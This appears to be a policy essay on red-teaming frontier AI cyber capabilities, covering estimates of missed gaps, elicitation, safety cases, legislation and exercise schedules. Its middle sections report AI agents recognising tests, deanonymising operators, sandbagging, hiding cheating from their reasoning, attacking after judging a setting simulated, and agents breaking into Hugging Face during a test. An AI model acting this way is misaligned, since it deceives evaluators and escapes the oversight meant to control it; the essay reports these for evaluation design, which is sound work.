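One red team cannot tell how many gaps it has missed, but two teams that work separately can estimate how many they have both missed from how many they both found. Suppose team A finds 30 gaps in a company's defences and team B finds 24, including 12 that team A also found. Team B has found 40% of team A's gaps. If it was equally good at finding the gaps that team A missed, its 24 findings are 40% of all the gaps, and the total is 60. Between them the teams have found 42 different gaps, so about 18 remain unfound.

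Biologists count animals this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on working with AI tools, calls the formula the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection, in which reviewers look for defects in a program or document. Managers use it to decide whether to continue an inspection. The less the inspectors' findings overlap, the more defects probably remain.

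However, two teams are not really enough. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. With two, luck has a large effect. If the overlap had been 9 gaps, the estimate would be 80 gaps in total, with 35 unfound. If it had been 15, the estimate would be 48 in total, with 9 unfound.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) specifies that the calculation needs the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found. In the example, these are 18, 12 and 12. Red teams may find it hard to agree on such numbers, because one team might report "weak passwords" as a single gap while the other lists seven accounts. The hijacking competition had a similar difficulty with the participant who wrote 63 nearly identical attacks. If both teams record their findings in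 the same gap table, organisers can at least see which ones match.

A more serious problem is that some gaps are easier to find than others. Suppose the company has 100 gaps, 40 easy to find and 60 hard. Team A finds 24 easy gaps and 6 hard ones, and team B finds 20 easy and 4 hard. If the teams search independently, about 12 of the easy gaps will be on both lists (24 × 20 / 40), and probably none of the hard ones (6 × 4 / 60 = 0.4). As before, the teams report 30 and 24 gaps, with 12 in common, and conclude that they missed 18. They actually missed 58, more than three times as many.

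Cybersecurity is likely to have this problem. Any competent team looks for plain-text passwords, which CISA's red team found repeatedly. But a flaw unknown to the software's maker may take months to discover, and an intelligence service can spend that long looking. The estimate therefore misses most of the gaps that only the most capable attackers would use.

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method for different assumptions about whether all bugs are equally easy to find and all testers equally skilled. The simple formula works well if one team is better than the other, but not if some gaps are harder to find than others. Accounting for those differences in difficulty requires more than two teams.

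The estimate can also be too high. If one team specialises in AI models and the other in networks, they will find few of the same gaps even if together they find nearly every gap, and if there is no overlap the formula gives no answer. *Context Engineering* gives an example from document review, where one tool found almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors and another found almost all of them. Combining two such different reviewers is a good way to find defects, but their lists overlap too little to estimate how many remain.

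Organisers who hire two teams with similar skills should treat the estimated number of unfound gaps as a minimum. If 18 would be too many for the company to accept, it doesn't matter much that the real number may be 58. UK AISI and CAISI could try the method on a developer's safeguards by searching separately for the same length of time before comparing their lists.

### Weak elicitation

All these calculations assume that the testers got the model to do its best. UK AISI explains that a larger computing budget did little for many older models, which soon got stuck because they lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from a mistake. Newer models keep making progress and gain much more from extra computing. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore lead testers to underestimate this year's.

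Some tests understate ability on purpose. In its set of shorter cyber tasks, UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple software, and it says both restrictions artificially lower success rates. Without the token limit, the best models would succeed so often that the institute could no longer calculate the length of task they can handle. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 complete nearly all of the longest tasks in the set, which take a human expert up to 12 hours. The restrictions are sensible for comparing models, but a hospital that treated the score as the most a model can do would badly underestimate its attackers.

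It can also be hard to tell why a model failed. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones as far as step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI, which made no special effort at elicitation in this test, says that such a result does not show whether a model lacked the necessary cyber skill or could not carry out a long plan. This matters to defenders because a moderately skilled criminal could supply the plan and leave the technical work to the model. Supplying a missing technical skill would be much harder.

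Testers can reduce the problem by reporting success rates at several budgets. If the rate is still rising at the largest budget they tried, failures at that budget are weak evidence that the model cannot do the task. If the rate has stayed flat over a tenfold increase in budget, the failures are much stronger evidence, though better tools or human guidance might still change the result.

### Models that recognise a test

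A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI reported putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed environment on the institute's research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can do this can probably also tell when it is being evaluated.

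The evidence that an agent would act differently once it knew comes from Anthropic's three incidents, not from the experiment. One model attacked after deciding that it was in a simulation, another stopped when its target looked real, and a third carried on regardless. These runs suggest that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can affect what it does, but there are too few of them to show how often.

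The effect of test recognition depends on what the test measures. In a capability evaluation, a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so appear harmless. In a test of whether agents stay within their scope, it might behave better than in real use because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A success in a capability evaluation still shows that the model has the capability, as when GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal on Zero Energy 12 times. Test recognition therefore mainly weakens results that show no problem, which were already weak evidence.

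UK AISI found that models did not reliably report cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A model that had recognised a test might also fail to report it, so asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. The institute has also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

A simpler check would be to run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company name and empty mailboxes, and once with a more lifelike network. If the model does much better or worse in one version, the signs affect its performance. The organisers would learn less from equal results, because the model may have noticed signs in the lifelike version that they overlooked.

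### From a result to assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A red-team result can contribute to assurance but needs other evidence alongside it, starting with retests of repairs. Majumdar and colleagues argue that organisations should track each finding, rank it by risk, repair it, and verify that the repair has not caused new problems. They say that red-teaming otherwise becomes a performance. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows why verification matters.

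AI models are harder to retest than ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a software flaw with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known vulnerabilities in AI systems have no known fix. They recommend that red teams report such a vulnerability as a class, with each working attack as one example. A developer may block one jailbreak while others in its class still work, so the red team should repeat the original attack and then try variants the developer has not seen. If ten variants fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 26%, and it applies only to the kinds of variant the team thought of.

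An organisation's own account of its repairs is limited evidence that they work. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident, and announced on 1 October that it had made the promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations. The NCSC supported the work. The evidence would be stronger if an outside red team had tried to escape the new test environment and failed.

Data on real incidents would also help, because criminals do not follow the organisers' scenario. They can be treated as another team in the capture-recapture calculation. If intruders at similar companies had used 20 different gaps, and 12 of those were among the 42 that the two red teams found, the red teams would have found about 60% of the gaps that attackers use.

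There is hardly any data for such a comparison. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Reports like this establish that attacks happen, but checking an exercise against them would also require details of how the attackers got in, what the model did for them and which defences failed. Intrusions that nobody notices are missing from the data, so a year without reported incidents may only reflect poor detection.

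The evidence then has to go into an explicit argument, which UK AISI calls a safety case, that sets out the reasons for believing an AI system is safe in one specific setting. In November 2024 the institute published a template for part of a safety case arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI can hardly make that argument for the Astra models any more. It would have to argue that safeguards, limits on access and the defences of likely targets prevent the models from doing serious harm. In May 2025 UK AISI published an example of a safety case based on safeguards.

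The invented water company could make a modest argument of this kind. Suppose it claims that a criminal using the public version of a model could not stop its billing for more than a day. It has three pieces of evidence from its exercises:

- The model's safeguards block 90% of attacks.
- The SOC stops 90% of the attacks that get past the safeguards.
- Staff restore billing from backups within a day in 90% of the remaining cases.

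If the three defences fail independently, 0.1% of attacks succeed (10% of 10% of 10%). But an intruder with an administrator's password might silence the alerts and delete the backups. If the backups always fail when the SOC does, 1% of attacks succeed, ten times as many. Testing the three defences separately would not have revealed this. Once the company has written its argument down, somebody can question the assumption of independence, and the next red team can test it by starting with an administrator's password.

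The 90% for safeguards may include attacks that failed because the model wasn't able to help, rather than because the safeguards blocked them. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards might always include an unguarded version of the same model, so organisers can compare the two.

### Decisions that don't need the full argument

Most decisions do not require all this evidence, which few organisations will ever have. The NCSC listed the limits of the Zero Energy results and still told organisations to review their risk assessments. That was reasonable because a review takes little effort and the advice is sound even if the models do much worse on real networks. UK AISI used frontier models for two weeks to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, which was worth doing however many other flaws remained.

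Partial evidence is a better reason for taking a precaution than for leaving one out. Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones could have been anywhere from 7% to 65%, but that uncertainty may not matter to a company with similar weaknesses, which should repair them in either case. It does matter to a developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards. Even if the model has failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, which is far too high to ignore.

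Precautions can also do harm, including to defenders. An agency that delays a model on weak evidence, for example, may keep a useful tool from the hospitals it wants to protect. When a wrong decision could do this much harm, it makes sense to pay for more runs or a second team first.

Partial evidence does harm when people treat it as complete. Managers tend to spend money on whatever the last exercise tested, and a company that has just passed a test of its mail filter may put off checking its backups. Organisers can make this less likely by printing the cells marked "not tested" next to the results, along with an estimate of how many gaps the team missed. A board that reads "42 gaps found, probably at least 18 missed" is unlikely to think it has seen them all.

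## How often an exercise should be repeated

An estimate that two red teams missed 18 gaps applies only to the network and the models that existed at the time of the exercise. A few months later the company will have changed its systems and attackers will have better models. How much this matters depends on how fast models improve and on what the organisers do between exercises.

### What laws and bills require

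Congress could most easily create a yearly exercise through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill it passes every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the 2026 act requires the Defense Department to hold cyber tabletop exercises and bars it from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing. But those tabletop exercises are about how to command cyber forces and would reveal little about what a frontier model can do.

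The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its 2027 defence bill lists AI and cyber measures, including security standards for AI agents and an independent review of Cyber Command, but no yearly exercise on frontier models. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. The full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). But Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that lawmakers were still trying to add limits on chip exports, so the final text could differ from both versions.

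The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Developers count as large if they have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass without undergoing a simulated attack. An earlier draft would have had licensed verifiers check large developers twice a year, according to a news report that ArcaMax reprinted. The bill's co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text had not been released by the end of the month.

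A 2025 bill comes closer to red-teaming. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have the Energy Department attack advanced models with methods that match or exceed the jailbreaks the department expects, and would ban the release of a model whose developer refused to take part. The duty to take part is thus tied to a model's release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys many newer proposals, including incident reports, emergency shutdowns and a NIST-led testing process, but describes none as a yearly red-team exercise.

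Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers financial firms rather than AI developers, but its method is closer to a red-team exercise. It requires firms selected by regulators to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. The tests run on live systems at least every three years, unless a regulator asks for a different frequency. The act doesn't require testers to use a frontier model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but doesn't set an annual schedule.

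An organiser could therefore borrow the yearly date from the audit laws and the method from the financial tests.

### How fast a result ages

UK AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. If this length doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that *D* was 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

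| Time since the exercise | Growth if the length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. For software engineering tasks, METR estimates a doubling about every 4.2 months, which would mean growth of 7.2 times in a year. UK AISI considers the two sets of estimates consistent.

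Suppose a company holds an exercise in March 2026 and plans the next for March 2027. In the first exercise, the best model can reliably complete attacks that take an expert one hour, while the company's most valuable system would take an expert four hours to reach. The exercise would find that the system is out of the model's reach. But the length of attack that models can complete would only have to double twice to reach four hours. At the slower rate, that would happen in July 2027, four months after the second exercise. At the faster rate, it would happen around the end of 2026, two or three months before the second exercise.

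The real date could be earlier because a criminal who can make repeated attempts doesn't need 80% reliability. But UK AISI warns that its estimates do not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

Events in 2026 give a rougher check on the calculation. The March team might have used Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished The Last Ones in UK AISI's tests. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in April, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was finishing Zero Energy in every run. The company's report would have been badly out of date within weeks, about eleven months before the next exercise.

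Some findings stay valid longer than others. If a model broke in with a particular method in March, a criminal with the same model can probably still use that method in December, unless the company has fixed the flaw. A finding that an attack failed goes out of date much sooner, because a newer model may succeed. Findings about the defenders are somewhere in between. An overloaded security operations center that ignored real alerts in March is unlikely to have improved on its own, but one that did well may have lost its best analyst, or may face an attacker that now finishes in hours instead of days.

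Organisers can also set the interval by deciding how much growth they will accept between exercises. A yearly exercise allowed growth of 2.8 times when the doubling time was 8 months. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have to repeat the exercise every seven months to stay within that limit. The EU's financial tests are three years apart, which would allow growth of 23 times at the slower rate and about 200 times at the faster one. Nobody should trust either trend for that long, but a bank would be unwise to rely on a three-year-old result about AI attackers.

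### Four possible timetables

| Timetable | What it catches best | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Failed repairs and slow changes in a company's defences | New models for up to a year | A large exercise at a predictable time |
| At each major release | New abilities of the model | Unreleased models, and better tools for old ones | Enough testers for every release |
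| After a trigger | Sudden jumps, and weaknesses that an incident reveals | Changes that nobody notices or that fall below the trigger | A team and budget on standby |
| Continuous | Problems during training and internal use | Weaknesses in the organisations that attackers would hit | Permanent staff and deep access |

A new model can suddenly change the results, which is a reason to test at each release, but doing so requires a lot of capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release, under which a developer could launch its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

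The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each had four major releases a year, testers would face 20 deadlines. UK AISI needed four days to run GPT-6.2 Astra on a range it had already built, so 20 such tests would take about 80 days. But if every release needed a three-month assessment like CISA's, five teams would have to work full-time all year. It is therefore practical to test a model's abilities and safeguards at each release, but wasteful to test the defenders that often, because their habits do not change every time a developer publishes a new version.

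Someone must also decide what counts as a major release. A developer could give a stronger model the same name, as happened with the two versions of Mythos Preview. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department define a "substantial modification", with examples such as a new fine-tuning option, a new feature or the release of a model's weights. This would help, but an outsider can write better software for an existing model without any new release. The 30-day access period in the US framework has the same limitation.

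If a trigger sets the schedule, organisers test only when they have a reason. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* says UK AISI plans to repeat the exercise on its own research platform "as model capabilities change". The two-week exercise used less than £1,000 of tokens, and one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. Human time was the larger cost. Pointing a model at the source code took the least preparation but produced so many doubtful reports that it took more of experienced engineers' time than either of the other methods.

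At these prices, a company could afford to repeat the test whenever a stronger model appears. The exercise also revealed a gap in detection, because a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use login credentials.

Triggers are hard to define, as the AI Kill Switch Act illustrates. This House bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. However, it covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach might not have counted, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

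An organiser should write the trigger down in advance and make it easy to check. It could be the first time a model finishes a cyber range that no earlier model could finish, or a break-in at a similar company through a weakness the last exercise didn't test. But the first trigger requires somebody to keep testing new models, and the second works only after a victim has been harmed and has published enough detail about the break-in.

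Continuous testing could avoid some of this delay. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could examine a model while the company is still training it, or one the company never intends to release. They could also question decisions as staff make them. At OpenAI in June, on-call staff decided that a suspicious test could continue, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. An outsider with access to the same alert might have objected, but the effect would have depended on whether they had the authority to stop the test, or at least to tell somebody outside the company.

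This arrangement has drawbacks besides the cost of salaries. Evaluators who share an office with developers for years may come to see the company's problems as its staff do, and they depend on the company for access. Rotating them would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn the systems. The evaluators also test only the model's side of an attack, so one at Anthropic may learn a great deal about Claude without learning whether a water utility reads its alerts.

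### The case for a yearly date

Of the four timetables, only the yearly one guarantees another test for an organisation where nothing seems to have happened. A utility's backups may slowly stop working while it releases no models and reports no incidents, so neither a release nor a trigger would prompt the test it needs.

A fixed date also makes it easier to get money, because governments and companies set budgets by the year and an organiser can ask for a known sum well in advance. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A budget that depends on incidents is harder to defend after a year with few incidents.

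Regular work keeps a red team together. Its members need to know networks, AI models and the legal limits of a test, and an organiser who hires them only after an emergency will have to compete with others doing the same. CISA's cancelled contracts show that red-team capacity can disappear. Congress evidently saw a similar risk at the Defense Department when it protected some of the department's red teams in the 2026 act.

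A fixed date also makes results harder to manipulate. If a company can choose when to hold its exercise, it may wait until it has repaired the flaws it knows about, or avoid the month after a powerful new model appears. A fixed date does give staff time to prepare, but organisers can reduce this problem by announcing the month and keeping the day secret.

Finally, scheduling the next exercise sets a deadline for repairs. Managers who know the same team will return in March have a reason to finish by February, and the team can start by repeating the attacks that worked last time. Serious flaws need a retest sooner, within days or weeks, and the yearly exercise can then check that the repairs still work after a year of changes to the network.

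Even so, a year is too long to wait between tests of a model's abilities. A sensible organiser would hold the full exercise, with defenders, once a year and run a small standard test on each major release. If a new model passed a stage that had stopped its predecessors, the organiser would reopen the matching rows of the gap table and test only those defences. In the imagined company, Mythos Preview's results in April could have led to a new test of how intruders spread between machines, without another full exercise. The March 2027 report would then show roughly when each gap opened, which can't be worked out from the two annual exercises alone.

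### Keeping the years comparable

A yearly series of exercises is useful only if its results are comparable from year to year, and rapid AI progress makes this difficult. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a statement in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". It also quotes David Slater of Armadin, who says his company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells continuous red-teaming, so Slater has an interest in making other tests look inadequate, but UK AISI's results support the same conclusion.

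Once models solve every task, organisers have to add harder ones, because the old tasks reveal little about the newest models. Organisers would lose the comparison with earlier years if they replaced the whole test, so they can carry some tasks over, as school examinations usually do with questions.

In a hypothetical example, the 2026 exercise has 40 tasks and the best model solves 24. The organisers keep 20 of the tasks for 2027, 10 of which that model had solved, and replace the other 20 with harder ones. The best model of 2027 also solves 24 of 40, which looks like a year without progress. The organisers then run the 2026 model again.

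| Model and date of test | 20 tasks kept from 2026 | 20 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 model, tested in 2026 | 10 solved | |
| 2026 model, tested again in 2027 | 11 solved | 1 solved |
| 2027 model, tested in 2027 | 18 solved | 6 solved |

The newer model is clearly better. The old model's extra success in the second year may be due to luck or better tools, and retesting it keeps the organisers from crediting the whole improvement between years to the new model. The retest also gives the new tasks a baseline score, so they can replace the old tasks once models solve the old ones every time. Each cell should be based on several runs.

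This requires the old model to be available. Developers withdraw models, sometimes after only a few months, so organisers should arrange continued access before the first exercise. They could also include an open-weight model, because they can keep a copy of it.

A task can become easier even if it doesn't change. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, has models attack real products such as phones, databases and hosted software, with their normal defences on and no planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains that a flaw that was secret one week may be public the next. A model that appears to discover the flaw may have read about it instead.

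Irregular ties each evaluation to a "snapshot", a timestamped record of the exact challenges, software versions, settings, goals and scoring rules. It treats scores as comparable only within the same snapshot and at the same moment, since a model tested in September may beat one tested in June because the snapshot became easier in between.

Freezing the software is necessary but not enough, because a 2027 model attacking software from 2026 may know a year's worth of newly published flaws from its training. The result would still be a fair warning to a company that never updates, but it would exaggerate the model's skill at finding new flaws. If both models attack only the current versions, those published flaws should matter less, and the organisers can compare the models under the same conditions. The organisers should report the results for frozen and current software separately, because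 companies that update promptly need a different answer from those that don't.

Irregular also tries to estimate how hard a target is before any model attacks it. It considers how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched the product for flaws, how many steps an attack needs and how strong the defences are. It then rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The organisers of an annual exercise could use such ratings to replace a retired task with one of similar difficulty, but the ratings are guesses, which Irregular checks against the models' results.

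Partial credit is useful on the hardest tasks, where every model fails. Irregular puts hidden markers in the systems to show how far a model got. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to see which apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the final goal. UK AISI could add similar markers to a range like Zero Energy, which has no list of steps to count.

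Scoring can also change. FrontierCyber uses automated checks, human experts and an AI agent that grades records against examples the experts have marked. Organisers of a yearly exercise should have the new graders mark some of last year's records without seeing the old scores. If the new marks are consistently higher than the old ones, part of the apparent progress comes from more lenient grading.

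Defenders are harder to hold constant than models because they remember past attacks. Staff who faced simulated ransomware last March may recognise it at once the next time, which would show that they learned to handle that program. Organisers need to repeat the old attack to check that the repair worked, and to run a new one of similar difficulty to test whether detection has improved. They should time both and publish the times separately.
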